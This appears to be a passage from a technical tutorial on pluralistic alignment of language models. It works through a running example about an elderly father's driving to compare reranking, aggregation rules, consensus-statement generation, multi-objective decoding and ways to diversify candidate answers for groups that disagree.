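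The company that runs the assistant may also have preferences about how it behaves. *MetaAlign* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) handles this by training the language model itself. It puts the provider's and user's preferences in separate parts of the prompt, each of which can put safety first, put helpfulness first or express no preference. A table specifies in advance what the model should do for each of the nine combinations. Systems that steer at inference time need a similar rule, even if it is only a cap on the weights a user can choose.

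### Steering over a whole conversation

Nearly all the experiments so far judged a single reply. In *Model vs. User* (October 2026), Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues tested whether steering lasts when the user keeps pushing the other way. They wrote ten scenarios about two conflicts between values that people can reasonably hold: self-direction against security, much like the conflict over the father's driving, and concern for everyone's welfare against personal power. The assistants were a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters and two Llama models with 8 and 70 billion. Another language model played the user for ten turns.

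Liscio and colleagues steered the assistants in four ways. They put an instruction in the system prompt, added reminders whenever a judge detected drift, or shifted the model's internal activations towards a value, with a fixed or an adaptive strength. After each reply, a simple classifier used the activations to estimate which of the two values the assistant favoured.

Without steering, the models leaned towards self-direction and everyone's welfare. When the assistant's steering and the user pushed in opposite directions, the side that matched this leaning prevailed in 39 of 48 cases, whether it was the user or the steering. The two pushes may have cancelled out and left the original leaning in place, rather than the leaning overpowering the steering. Either way, the practical result is the same for a group whose values differ from the model's.

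Averages over a conversation also hid a rapid decline in one model's score. With a system prompt favouring self-direction and a user pushing for security, the Qwen model scored 2.10 on the first turn, then between 0.1 and 0.4 from the second turn on. The smaller Llama model's score held steady. Changing the activations had more lasting effects when it worked against the model's leaning, but in some directions the text broke down into repetition. Steering Qwen towards security at the fixed strength reduced its coherence from about 83 out of 100 to 25 or lower.

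None of the four methods used a reward model, so the results don't apply directly to methods that do. Token-level guidance might last longer than a system prompt, because it acts on every new token while the prompt gets farther away as the conversation grows. Reranking can choose only among responses the base model generates, and the steep fall in REAR's scores over long conversations suggests that reranking would weaken too. The measurements are also limited, because both sides of each conversation were language models and nobody checked the classifier against human judgement. A developer who offers personal steering should still test it over whole conversations, and for users on both sides of a disagreement.

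### People who have to share an answer

Separate rewards don't help people who need a shared answer, like the brother and sister who have to agree on what to tell their father. Their choice also affects other people on the road, whose preferences are in neither set of weights. If the program combines the two groups' rewards according to group size, it gets the fixed reward again and returns A. But it can also combine them by other rules. A method called RMOD sets the weights to protect whichever goal is doing worst.

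## Choosing one answer for a group that disagrees

Suppose a health service has to publish one reply to the driving question for all families, so it can't give answer A to group 1 and answer B to group 2. The program can still use reranking to look for a compromise. It samples candidates as usual, scores each one once per group, and applies an aggregation rule, which turns several people's scores into one choice. It then returns the winner.

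### What different rules choose

The table gives each answer's value under four rules, with two settings for the last.

| Rule | A | B | C | D | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating | 2.40 | 1.60 | 1.80 | 1.00 | A |
| Lowest rating | 0 | 0 | 1.80 | 1.00 | C |
| Product of ratings | 0 | 0 | 1.80 | 1.00 | C |
| Entropic rule, ρ = 0.1 | 2.20 | 1.41 | 1.80 | 1.00 | A |
| Entropic rule, ρ = 1 | 0.89 | 0.50 | 1.80 | 1.00 | C |

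Under the average, 60 people who are very satisfied with A outweigh 40 who rate it 0. The lowest-rating rule uses only the rating of whoever is worst off, an idea economists associate with the philosopher John Rawls. The product rule raises each group's rating to the power of its share of users and multiplies the results, so an answer that either group rates 0 gets 0 overall.

The entropic rule lies between the average and the lowest rating. Its value for an answer is

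V = −(1/ρ) × log( 0.6 × exp(−ρ × r1) + 0.4 × exp(−ρ × r2) )

where r1 and r2 are the groups' ratings and ρ sets the aversion to risk. When ρ is close to zero, V is close to the average, and when ρ is very large, V approaches the lowest rating. For small ρ, V is roughly the average minus ρ/2 times the variance of the ratings. A's average is 0.6 higher than C's, but its variance is 3.84 and C's is zero, so the choice switches from A to C when ρ passes about 0.3.

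We can get the same value by imagining a pessimist who can shift weight towards dissatisfied people, with a penalty of 1/ρ for each nat of KL divergence from the groups' true shares. At the switching point, the pessimist puts about 70 per cent of the weight on group 2 when judging A. At ρ = 1, the figure is 97 per cent. These weights follow the tilting formula from the first section, applied to people instead of answers and tilted towards low ratings instead of high ones.

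### Fairness before and after a draw

The program could also choose at random. If it returns A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4, group 1's expected rating is 2.4 and group 2's is 1.6. Choosing each with probability 0.5 gives both groups an expected rating of 2.0, which is higher than the 1.8 they would get from C. But after the draw, one group has an answer it rates 4 and the other has an answer it rates 0, so C gives the fairer outcome.

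Which of these matters more depends on how often the group has to choose. If the health service publishes a hundred such replies and draws separately for each, group 2 will get its favourite on about 40 under the 60/40 lottery, and the luck will roughly even out. A family decides only once whether the father should stop driving, so the luck can't even out. People may also dislike the gamble itself. Someone who judged uncertain outcomes by the entropic rule would prefer C to the even lottery once ρ passed 0.1.

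The lottery makes sense only when one draw decides the answer for everyone. If each user got a separate draw, 40 per cent of group 1 would receive B even though the program could have given them A.

### Writing a statement a small group can accept

*Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022) applied this kind of reranking to political questions, such as whether to lower speed limits. The system works in four steps.

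1. Each member of a small group writes a short opinion.
2. A 70-billion-parameter language model, fine-tuned for the task, reads all the opinions and writes 16 candidate statements.
3. A reward model reads the question, one person's opinion and one candidate, and predicts how strongly that person would agree. It does this for every person and every candidate.
4. An aggregation rule combines the predictions, and the program returns the statement with the highest value.

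The rules all come from one formula. If u_i is the predicted agreement of person i, the value of a statement is

W = (average of u_i^(1−α))^(1/(1−α))

where α sets the aversion to inequality. At α = 0 this is the average, as α approaches 1 it becomes the product rule, and as α grows without limit it becomes the lowest rating. In the driving example, A and C tie at an α of about 0.36.

In tests with British participants, groups preferred the system's statements to those of prompted models without fine-tuning more than 70 per cent of the time. Participants also preferred the best statement to the best opinion written by another member of their group 65 per cent of the time. About half the questions split the group. In 40.8 per cent of those cases, the system produced at least one statement that everyone at least somewhat agreed with.

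Bakker and colleagues also tested whether the statements reflected the particular people in the group by secretly leaving out one or two members' opinions when generating some of the statements. The excluded members rated their agreement 0.47 points lower on a seven-point scale than the included members did, but both rated quality similarly.

The aggregation rule mattered much less. In a regression on the agreement ratings, the coefficient was 0.12 for adding the reranking step and 0.40 for fine-tuning the model that writes the statements. Switching from the average to the product or the lowest rating made no reliable difference to either the average member's agreement or the least satisfied member's. One likely reason is that the model had already read everyone's opinion, so most of the 16 candidates were compromises before the reranking. Every rule returns C if the pool contains only versions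 of C, so a developer can't infer from this null result what would happen with a pool that also contains A and B.

The Habermas Machine, which Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues presented in 2024, replaces the single round of reranking with voting and criticism. Blair and Larson (2025) explain in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* that a fine-tuned model writes complete candidate statements, a voting procedure chooses among them, and critiques of the result lead to revised statements. The critiques let the system repair a statement instead of only accepting or rejecting it.

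Voting can use rankings instead of numerical ratings, but the counting method still affects the result. In the driving example with noise-free users, majority voting picks A and the Borda count picks C. Blair and Larson also object that fairness enters only after the model has written the candidates. People can therefore vote only for compromises the model has written, and its biases may influence which ones it writes.

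### Penalising answers that divide raters

Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DARC*, use the entropic rule to rerank ordinary chatbot answers. Each candidate needs several satisfaction scores r_1 to r_n, ideally from n different people, and its value is

V = −(1/ρ) × log( (1/n) × Σ exp(−ρ × r_i) )

(The paper uses beta for ρ.) A candidate's risk premium is its average score minus V, which is zero when all its scores are equal. In the example at ρ = 1, A's risk premium is 1.51 and C's is zero.

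The basic version returns the candidate with the highest V. A second version, DARC-τ, first removes candidates whose risk premium exceeds a limit τ. A third, DARC-ε, considers candidates whose V is within ε of the best and returns the one whose scores have the smallest standard deviation. This last version switches to the compromise at a lower ρ. With ε = 0.25, it would choose C over A once ρ passed about 0.18.

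Another, purely statistical reason to penalise spread is that an average from a few raters is less certain when they disagree. If five users drawn at random rated the answers in the driving example, A's average would fall below C's 32 per cent of the time, although A's true average is higher. Zou and colleagues prove a lower limit on the true average that falls as the standard deviation rises. They show that choosing the candidate with the highest limit amounts to choosing the one with the highest average after subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation. The statistical reason weakens as the number of raters grows, but the fairness reason does not, because group 2 still rates A at 0 however many people the developer asks.

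In the human evaluation, five people rated each answer from 0 to 10. The table covers the 20% of prompts with the most disagreement. The spread is the average standard deviation of the five ratings, and the last column is the average score for the worst 10% of prompts.

| Method | Mean score | Spread | Worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 7.62 | 1.00 | 6.10 |
| Best-of-Poisson tuned with HedgeTune | 7.83 | 0.87 | 6.81 |
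| DARC | 8.18 | 0.74 | 7.43 |
| DARC-ε | 8.34 | 0.65 | 7.60 |

Across all prompts, DARC-ε raised the mean from 7.56 to 8.08 and cut the spread from 0.67 to 0.55. Zou and colleagues also sorted the prompts by how much raters disagreed about the best-of-N answer. Among the prompts with the least disagreement, four in five comparisons were ties. Among those with the most, DARC-ε won 51 per cent of comparisons and lost 4 per cent.

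Part of the fall in spread may be chance. Prompts selected for unusually high disagreement tend to show less of it when people rate a different answer, and HedgeTune, which does not account for disagreement between people, also lowered the spread. The mean went up too, whereas switching from A to C in the driving example lowers it, because group 1 really does prefer A. Many of the answers DARC avoided were simply worse. In one case, best-of-N chose a long-winded explanation of a simple matrix identity, and in another, an answer that misdescribed the structure of a pop song and then included a long passage of lyric-like text.

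A question about whether the US firearms agency violates Americans' rights came closer to a real conflict. The best-of-N answer argued forcefully against the agency, and five raters gave it 9, 1, 6, 5 and 4. DARC-ε chose a calmer account of the agency's legal position, which they rated 7, 8, 8, 6 and 7. The first rater's score fell by 2 points, and the second's rose by 7.

### What an automatic disagreement signal measures

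Few developers can ask five people to rate every candidate, so DARC can also estimate disagreement automatically. A language model rewrites each candidate several times, changing the wording or format but not the meaning. A reward model then scores all the versions, and DARC uses the standard deviation of those scores as its estimate of how much people would disagree. The overall human results above match the figures Zou and colleagues report elsewhere for answers selected using this estimate, so DARC probably chose those answers without seeing any human ratings.

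Across prompts, the signal has a rank correlation of 0.65 with the standard deviation of human ratings. The correlation falls to 0.41 after controlling for average reward and answer length. Of the 100 prompts with the highest signal, 64 were also among the 100 on which people disagreed most, compared with about 20 expected by chance.

The signal measures how sensitive a reward model is to wording, which can be high even when people agree completely. One prompt asked what position a runner is in after overtaking the person in second place. The raters all gave the correct answer the same score, but the reward model's scores varied widely with the phrasing. The signal can also be low when people disagree. It was zero for a probability calculation that stopped before the final result, and close to zero for a list of creative activities for children, where raters disagreed because their tastes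 differed.

In the driving example, every paraphrase of "tell him to stop" gives the same advice, so a fixed reward model with consistent scores would give them all about 2.4. The signal for A would be near zero, so the program would register no risk and return A to everyone. The signal can detect a disagreement over tone or length much more easily than a conflict of values, such as one over what the father should do.

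Zou and colleagues tried a mixture of rewrites, half of which also removed flattery, padding and rigid formatting. The signal's correlation with human disagreement rose slightly, to 0.67. They describe the signal as a screen for prompts that may need human attention, which is a reasonable use. A developer who knows that users fall into groups should instead score each candidate separately for each group.

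### Protecting the lowest-scoring goal during generation

An aggregation rule can also guide the base model while it writes. Robust multi-objective decoding (RMOD), which Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models*, introduced, keeps the weighted sum from the previous section but sets the weights against the program. It looks for the distribution q that maximises

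min over w of [ Σ w_g × V_g(q) ] − beta × KL(q ‖ p)

where V_g(q) is the average value of the next piece of text for goal g, and the weights w_g are at least 0 and add up to 1. The minimum always puts the weight on whichever goal is doing worst. For any fixed weights, the best q is the tilted distribution for the weighted sum, so the program only has to find the weights for which the tilted distribution's goal value is lowest. This is a convex problem with one unknown per goal, which makes it quick to solve.

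In practice, RMOD works like the blockwise version of Controlled Decoding, with 16 candidates of 16 tokens each and a separate value function for each goal. For every block, it starts with equal weights, adjusts them repeatedly towards the worst case, and keeps the candidate with the highest weighted value. If a block is a whole answer, this is a form of best-of-N with new weights chosen for each set of candidates.

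In the driving example with whole answers, the two groups' ratings as the goals, and beta = 1, the worst-case weights are about 0.45 for group 1 and 0.55 for group 2. Tilting with these weights gives A and B a probability of 0.34 each, C 0.11 and D 0.20. Both groups then have an expected rating of 1.77, compared with 1.78 for group 1 and 1.38 for group 2 under the unsteered base model. Group 2 therefore gains much more than group 1 loses.

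RMOD's selection step undoes this balance because it returns the highest-scoring candidate instead of drawing from the distribution. With those weights, B scores 2.2 while A and C score 1.8, so the program would return B, which group 1 rates 0. It can't return C from any pool that also contains A and B, because no weighting of the two groups puts C first. When the blocks are whole answers, ranking each candidate by its lowest rating is simpler and returns C.

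Short blocks reduce the problem because the program sets new weights after each one. If the opening supports the father's independence, that goal is more likely to be met, so the program shifts weight towards safety and the next block may add a condition. Son and colleagues got better results with blocks of 16 tokens than with longer ones, although methods with fixed weights also did better with the shorter blocks.

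The RMOD experiments used a 2-billion-parameter base model and goals such as helpfulness and harmlessness, not the preferences of real people. The main measure was how often an answer's lowest score across the goals was higher than the lowest score of the base model's answer. With GPT-4o as the judge, RMOD won 59.1 per cent of these comparisons. The same blockwise method with equal weights won 57.6 per cent, a difference small enough to be chance even with a thousand prompts. RMOD's advantage was larger when the reward models that guided the search also judged the answers.

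On another dataset with up to ten goals, RMOD still outperformed equal weights, but the lowest score fell for both methods as goals were added. Finding the weights added less than 5 per cent to the running time. RMOD took 3.28 seconds per 100 tokens, compared with 1.0 for best-of-16 on complete answers and 0.32 for a single unguided answer.

### Building a consensus statement token by token

Blair and Larson use people's written opinions and don't train a reward model or value function. They represent each person by giving a language model that person's opinion and asking it to write in line with that opinion. The person's reward for a token is the probability the prompted model gives it. If one person wants the father to stop driving, the model with that person's opinion should give "stop" a higher probability than it otherwise would.

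Their first method produces a lottery over complete statements. It begins with a tree containing a few likely next tokens at each step, up to a maximum length. For every complete statement X in the tree, the program calculates u_i(X), the probability of X under person i's version of the model. It then finds the lottery probabilities that maximise the Nash welfare, which is the product of everyone's expected u_i. The program generates text from this lottery one token at a time. Each next token's probability is the total lottery probability of the statements that continue with it, divided by the total for all statements that begin with the text so far.

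For the ratings in the driving example, the rule gives exactly the 60/40 lottery between A and B. Best-of-Nash has a similar name but is a different rule, and it always returns A in this case.

A lottery that maximises Nash welfare is always in the core. To define the core, suppose a coalition with a share s of the people could control a share s of the probability and leave the rest unused. A lottery is in the core if no coalition could use its share to make at least one member better off than under the lottery and no member worse off. In the example, group 2 controls 40 per cent of the probability and could get an expected rating of at most 1.6, by putting all of it on B. The 60/40 lottery already gives it 1.6. Group 1 could likewise get at most 2.4 with its share, which the lottery already gives it.

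The proof starts at the maximum, where moving a little probability to any statement X can't raise the Nash welfare, so the average of u_i(X)/u_i(lottery) over all people is at most 1. In the example, this average is 1 for A, 1 for B, 0.9 for C and 0.5 for D. The same limit holds for any alternative lottery, because its expected ratings are averages over statements. If a coalition with share s could do better, the ratio would be at least 1/s for each member and more for at least one of them. The average over everyone would then exceed s × 1/s = 1, which contradicts the limit.

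Always returning C is not in the core, because Group 1 can secure 2.4 with its own share of the probability and C gives it only 1.8. The core therefore protects each group's proportional influence, including the majority's, but does not guarantee that everyone finds the final answer acceptable.

The guarantee also covers only the statements in the tree. With two options per token, a 50-token statement has about 10^15 possible versions, so the program has to work with larger chunks of text and leave most statements out. Blair and Larson prove that the resulting loss of Nash welfare has no fixed limit. If the tree in the driving example lacked B, the best lottery would return C 73 per cent of the time and A the rest. Group 2's expected rating would fall from 1.6 to 1.31, even though the lottery would still be in the core for that smaller tree.

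### Searching for the statement that suits the least satisfied person

The second method returns the single statement with the highest value for whoever likes it least. Blair and Larson illustrate it in the 2026 version of the paper with two people, one who favours solar power and one who favours nuclear. A statement about investing in clean energy with a diverse portfolio has a probability of 0.56 under the first person's model and 0.63 under the second's. "Go nuclear" gets 0.20 and 0.60, so the search picks the diverse portfolio statement. The lottery would also choose it every time, since both people's models give it the highest probability.

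Real trees are too large to search completely. Beam search keeps the four best partial statements at each step, ranking each by its score for the person it suits least. Finite lookahead examines every continuation of up to four tokens, takes the first token of the best one, and repeats. Looking ahead matters because scoring only the next token tends to favor vague words that offend nobody. For example, "He should stop driving" might seem unacceptable to group 2 until "unless he passes an independent test" is added.

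They compared these searches with other methods on three issues from the Habermas Machine's data. They scored the statement by its perplexity for the least satisfied person. A perplexity of 4 means that the person's model gave each token a typical probability of one in four, so lower is better.

| Method | Average perplexity for the least satisfied person |
|---|---|
| Beam search | 2.87 |
| Finite lookahead | 4.18 |
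| Best-of-4 | 6.35 |
| Habermas Machine procedure, with Llama 3.1 8B | 9.67 |
| Habermas Machine's original statement | 15.69 |

These results show that the search optimises its own measure well, but they are weak evidence that people would like the statements better. The same 8-billion-parameter model wrote the statements, represented the people and calculated the perplexity. The original Habermas Machine statements came from a different, 70-billion-parameter model, and Blair and Larson note that this difference alone could make them look unlikely. Predictable prose also scores well on perplexity, whatever opinion it expresses.

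They tested whether the model's probabilities matched human opinion, using data from 42 people who had written about abortion and rated five statements each. The probabilities predicted the ratings better when the model saw more of a person's text, but the correlation was still fairly low with the full text. Bakker and colleagues used a trained reward model and asked the group members to rate the results, which is much stronger evidence for a method meant to find agreement.

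### Who chooses the rule

All these methods replace one value judgement with another. Choosing C over A means deciding that 40 people's strong dissatisfaction matters more than the extra satisfaction of 60, and no calculation can establish that. A fixed reward equally depends on a value judgement, since it already uses the average or something close to a Borda count. A separate rule makes that choice visible, and the health service can change it without retraining anything.

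The people affected could also help to choose the rule. Becquey, Cousins and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment Via Power-Mean Elicitation*, infer a rule from comparisons between two outcomes. They assume that a person judges an outcome by the power mean of the harms to each group,

M = (Σ w_g × s_g^p)^(1/p)

where s_g is the harm to group g and w_g is its weight. At p = 1 this is the average harm, and for very large p it is the harm to the worst-off group.

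In the driving example, if harm is the distance below a rating of 4, A causes no harm to group 1 and 4 points to group 2, while C causes 2.2 points to each. A person's choice between them shows whether their p is above 1.53 (they prefer C) or below it (they prefer A). Each further question narrows the possible range of p. On average, the procedure needed no more than ten questions.

So far the tests have used only language models, and the results depended on the starting point. When the questions began from the average rule, all four models ended up near it. When they began from the worst-off rule, the models tended to favour the worst-off group. Becquey and colleagues suggest that the models were going along with the position the first questions seemed to imply. People might do the same, so a developer should vary the starting point and check whether the answers change. If its users wanted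 different rules, the health service would still need a way to combine their answers.

### Comparing one person's ratings with another's

One person's rating of 4 may not mean the same as another person's. The table shows how the choice changes if group 2 uses the scale differently but keeps the same opinions.

| Change to group 2's ratings | Average | Lowest rating | Product | Entropic, ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
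| None | A | C | C | C |
| 2 points higher for every answer | A | A | A | A |
| Twice as high for every answer | B | C | C | C |

The first change doesn't affect which answer has the highest average, because adding a constant to one group's ratings raises every answer's average equally. The second change can, because it gives group 2 more influence. The product rule's choice can change under the first but not the second. It can also change when everyone's ratings shift equally. If all the ratings were 10 points higher, the product rule would choose A, at 12.2, over C, at 11.8. Raw reward-model scores are therefore unsuitable for the product rule, because their zero is arbitrary. Adding the same constant to all the ratings doesn't change the entropic rule's choice, but doubling them has the same effect as doubling ρ.

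Bakker and colleagues state that they assume ratings are comparable between people. This is a strong assumption for some rules because the reward model learned from pairs of statements rated by the same person. Such pairs show how much more that person likes one statement than another, but not whether one person is happier overall than another. The lowest-rating rule needs that overall comparison, while the average needs only the differences between statements.

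A developer could stretch each person's ratings to run from 0 to 1, but that treats someone with a mild preference like someone with a great deal at stake. Clearly describing what points on the scale mean is probably a better start. If everyone understands 0 as "I could not accept this answer", the lowest-rating rule at least compares ratings given in the same terms.

### Exaggerated and mistaken ratings

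People who know the rule may misreport their preferences. Under the average, group 2 could claim to rate C at 4 instead of 1.8, which would raise C's average to 2.68 and get them C instead of A. The lowest-rating rule is even easier to manipulate when applied to individuals, because one person can veto any answer by rating it 0. If one member of group 1 rated both C and D at 0, every answer would have a lowest rating of 0, and the program would return A if it broke the tie by average. Under the entropic rule with ρ = 1, about 29 per cent of all users would have to misreport in this way to get A.

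In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved that if a non-random rule can choose among three or more answers and doesn't simply follow one person, people can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences. Some lotteries avoid this problem. If the program draws one user at random and gives everybody that user's favourite, nobody can gain by lying. In the driving example this produces the same 60/40 lottery as Nash welfare, though the two methods differ in general. Asking for written opinions doesn't prevent exaggeration either. Bakker and colleagues showed that the statements their system generates depend on what people write, so someone could try to pull the result towards their view by writing a more extreme opinion.

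The program may also predict people's preferences wrongly, and the lowest-rating rule is especially sensitive to such errors. Suppose 100 people would all rate C at 1.8, and each prediction has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.5. The average prediction will be very close to 1.8, but the lowest will typically be about 0.55. The larger the group, the more the lowest prediction reflects a large underestimate rather than a person's low rating. Averaging the predictions within each subgroup before taking the minimum reduces this noise, but it hides anyone who disagrees with the rest of their subgroup. Another option is an entropic rule with a moderate ρ, which keeps any single prediction from determining the result.

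A small panel can also miss a whole group of users. If a developer asks five random users to rate the candidates, there is an 8 per cent chance that all five come from group 1. Every rule in the table would then return A, because nobody on the panel objects to it.

For an important decision, the most reliable check on the chosen answer is to ask the people it is meant for whether they accept it. Blair and Larson recommend that groups use the generated statements as material for discussion, not as binding decisions, until researchers understand the methods better.

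## What to do when no candidate answer suits everyone

Reranking can only return an answer that the base model has sampled, so a rule that favours compromises does not help when the candidate pool contains none. In the driving example, the base model gives answer C, the independent driving test, with probability 0.10. A pool of 4 therefore contains C 34 per cent of the time (1 − 0.9^4), and a pool of 16 contains it 81 per cent of the time. Without C, the lowest-rating rule usually returns D, the answer that takes no side, which both groups rate 1. This happens in 59 per cent of pools of 4. The remaining 6 per cent contain only A and B, so one group gets an answer it rates 0.

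If C's base probability were 0.001, a pool of 16 would contain it only 1.6 per cent of the time. For a 95 per cent chance of including it, the program would need about 3,000 samples, or 1.5 million model passes for answers of 500 tokens. A pool that large would also hold about 30 copies of a flattering answer like E, so the scorer would have to be very reliable. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) likewise concludes that, for best-of-N in general, extra samples improve the final answer only if the candidates are varied and the selector is good.

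### How many samples a compromise needs

*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this problem. A group of users can veto an answer if the group's share of all users, plus the base model's total probability for answers that every member prefers to it, exceeds 1 + ε. The small tolerance ε makes vetoes harder. The answers that no group can veto form the proportional veto core.

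With ε = 0, C is the only answer in the driving example that no group can veto. Group 2 makes up 40 per cent of users and prefers B, C and D to A. Those three answers have a total probability of 0.7, and 0.4 + 0.7 is more than 1, so group 2 can veto A. Group 1 can veto B in the same way. All users together can veto D, because everyone prefers C.

Chooi and colleagues prove that the core always has a probability of at least ε under the base model, so about 3/ε samples will include at least one member of the core 95 per cent of the time. The Habermas Machine samples 16 statements, which gives this guarantee only when ε is about 0.19 or more. In the driving example, group 2 can no longer veto A when ε is that large, so the guarantee would not protect group 2.

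Recognising a member of the core is harder than sampling one, and in the worst case takes a number of samples proportional to 1/ε². Chooi and colleagues give a procedure that needs at most that many, up to a logarithmic factor. It picks a user at random, deletes that user's least favourite answer from the pool, and repeats until one answer is left. In the driving example, the remaining answer is C when the pool is large.

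The guarantee depends heavily on what the base model tends to write. If the model rarely writes compromises, an answer can do well by this standard even when every user would prefer a compromise. For example, if C's probability fell to 0.001 and the other probabilities were scaled up to fill the gap, D would be in the core for any ε of 0.001 or more. D would then count as almost perfect common ground, although every user prefers C.

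### How varied model answers are

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025) compared the preferences of 15,000 survey participants in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India with models' answers to the same 60 everyday prompts. For each prompt, participants chose among an ordinary model answer and three hand-picked ones. Most of the hand-picked sets varied along one of two dimensions from research on world values, either from traditional to secular values or from survival (economic and physical security) to self-expression. Each of these sets had an answer at each end and a balanced one between them.

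Twenty-one language models then wrote their own answers, and GPT-4o judged which way each answer leaned compared with the balanced one. In English, all the models leaned towards secular values and self-expression. Only 41 per cent of people's scores matched or exceeded the lowest model scores on both dimensions. The lean was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved towards traditional and survival values.

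The most useful result for reranking is that a pool of four answers from the same model contained, on average, a traditional answer 15 per cent of the time and a survival answer 30 per cent of the time. Raising the temperature did not reliably help, because more random wording does not necessarily mean more varied values. Some of the spread among people is probably noise, since each person's score averages only a handful of choices, but noise does not explain why the models all leaned the same way.

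A reward model trained on such pools has the same gap, because raters can't compare answers that aren't in the pool. Zhang, Milli and colleagues tried to train models towards each end of the two dimensions, using candidates sampled independently. The trained models hardly differed from the originals, even when the candidates came from 21 models. When the candidates came from a single model but were deliberately varied, the fine-tuned models won about 70 to 90 per cent of comparisons on the chosen value. These figures measure what the models could learn rather than what people would prefer, because one automated judge both labelled the training data and scored the results.

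Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, studied uniformity on a larger set of models. They took 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time, and sampled 50 answers to each from every model. They turned each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measured the similarity of each pair, with 1 as the maximum. Answers to unrelated requests scored 0.1 to 0.2. For answers from the same model, the average similarity exceeded 0.8 in 79 per cent of cases. Between different models, the average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, so adding models to the pool may not add much variety.

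That last comparison makes the models look more repetitive than they are, because any two answers to the same request share a topic and usually a style. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) instead looked at pairs of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as describing time as a river and as a thief. Between 20 and 32 per cent of these pairs scored above 0.8. The rate for all same-request pairs in the original study was two to three times as high, so some of the repetition is real. Among 750 time metaphors from 15 newer models, 80.5 per cent used a river, but many less common images also appeared.

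Nobody has a good human baseline for these requests. Schaeffer and colleagues collected a small sample of human answers but discarded it because they suspected that language models had written most of them. The survey by Zhang, Milli and colleagues is stronger evidence of a mismatch with users because it measured people's choices directly.

Similarity scores are also a poor guide to coverage in a case like the driving question. "He should stop driving" and "He should stop driving unless he passes an independent test" are close in wording, but group 2 would rate them very differently. A developer should sample a batch of answers and count the distinct recommendations. If none of 100 answers suggests a test, the model probably produces C less than 3 per cent of the time.

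### Asking for varied candidates

Independent samples repeat each other because the model writes each one without access to the others. Zhang, Milli and colleagues asked one model, in a single prompt, for four responses representing diverse values. They call this negatively correlated sampling, since one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. The share of pools with a traditional answer rose from 15 to 60 per cent, and the share with a survival answer from 30 to 53 per cent. In the driving example, four different answers would always include C, because only four exist, but a real question has many more possible answers, so the list could still miss the compromise.

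Verbalized Sampling also asks the model for several answers at once, but with a probability for each. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, attribute much of the uniformity in models' answers to raters, who tend to prefer familiar text. If they are right, a reward model trained on those raters' choices may favour the most conventional candidate and undo the benefit of a varied pool. The stated probabilities may not be necessary. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the original Verbalized Sampling prompt with a plain request for a list of answers, using simple questions. With up to 100 answers, the plain request reached 93 per cent coverage with GPT-4o and 92 per cent with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, compared with 78 and 89 per cent for Verbalized Sampling.

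Rewording the prompt while still sampling answers one at a time has a smaller effect. Schaeffer and colleagues tried phrasings such as asking the model to write as a poet known for startling imagery. The text became much more varied, and the most common idea's share of the answers they could classify fell from 48 per cent to about 35. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance. Jiang and colleagues found that min-p sampling, which adjusts the cut-off for unlikely tokens to the model's confidence, also had little effect, with 61 per cent of answer pairs still scoring above 0.8 for similarity.

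A developer who can access the model's internal activations can also run several generations in parallel and steer them apart as they proceed, using the method described in *Exploring Diverse Generation Paths via Inference-time Stiefel Activation Steering* (2026). According to the paper, pushing too hard for variety can make text meaningless or irrelevant.

If the program already knows the opposing views, it can ask for a compromise directly. *Generating Place-Based Compromises Between Two Points of View* (2026) counts a compromise as successful only if it leaves both sides better off than they would be without one. If the family would otherwise get D, C passes this test, but A and B don't. The paper also uses contrasts between acceptable and inadequate compromises to train smaller models to write acceptable ones.

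The prompting methods need no retraining, but they have drawbacks. The model has to write the answers in a list one after another, so the user waits longer than for samples generated in parallel. A new prompt also changes the distribution the candidates come from. An answer included for variety may be worse in other ways, in which case the scorer still has to reject it.

### Letting each user choose from several answers

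Sometimes no single answer suits everyone, but the pool contains a suitable answer for each user. The program can then show several answers and let each user pick. If it shows both A and B, each group gets an answer it rates 4.

This partly works even without steering. Four independent samples from the base model include A 76 per cent of the time and B 59 per cent. If users pick their favourite of the four, both groups do as well as with personal reranking, averaging 3.37 and 2.90. The user has to read four answers, but the developer doesn't have to predict what the user wants.

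*Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (Cai and Zheng, 2026) compares a set of k answers with a single rival answer. The set wins if a randomly chosen user likes at least one of its answers at least as much as the rival. The paper proves that for every k there is a distribution from which k independently sampled answers win at least k/(k+1) of the time, whatever the rival. The guarantee is 50 per cent with one answer, 75 per cent with three and 90 per cent with nine.

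The proof uses a game with k+1 players. Each player submits one answer, and the player whose answer a random user likes best wins. The game has an equilibrium in which all players draw their answers from the same distribution. By symmetry, each player then wins at most 1/(k+1) of the time, if ties count as losses. No player can do better by switching to another answer, so no rival answer can beat the other k answers more than 1/(k+1) of the time.

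No method of choosing k answers can guarantee that users will prefer one of them to a rival answer more than k/(k+1) of the time. Suppose there are very many possible answers and every ranking of them is equally common among users. Given any k answers and a different rival, each of the k+1 is equally likely to be a user's favourite, so the rival wins 1/(k+1) of the time. The same symmetry limits best-of-N's win rate against the base model.

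A guarantee of 75 per cent applies to comparisons with one rival answer at a time, so far fewer than 75 per cent of users may see their favourite. If every ranking of 1,000 answers were equally common, a set of three would beat any particular rival for about three-quarters of users but include the favourite of only 0.3 per cent. Cai and Zheng's lay summary of *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* describes the method as getting closer to satisfying almost everyone, but when tastes vary this much, that could take a very large set.

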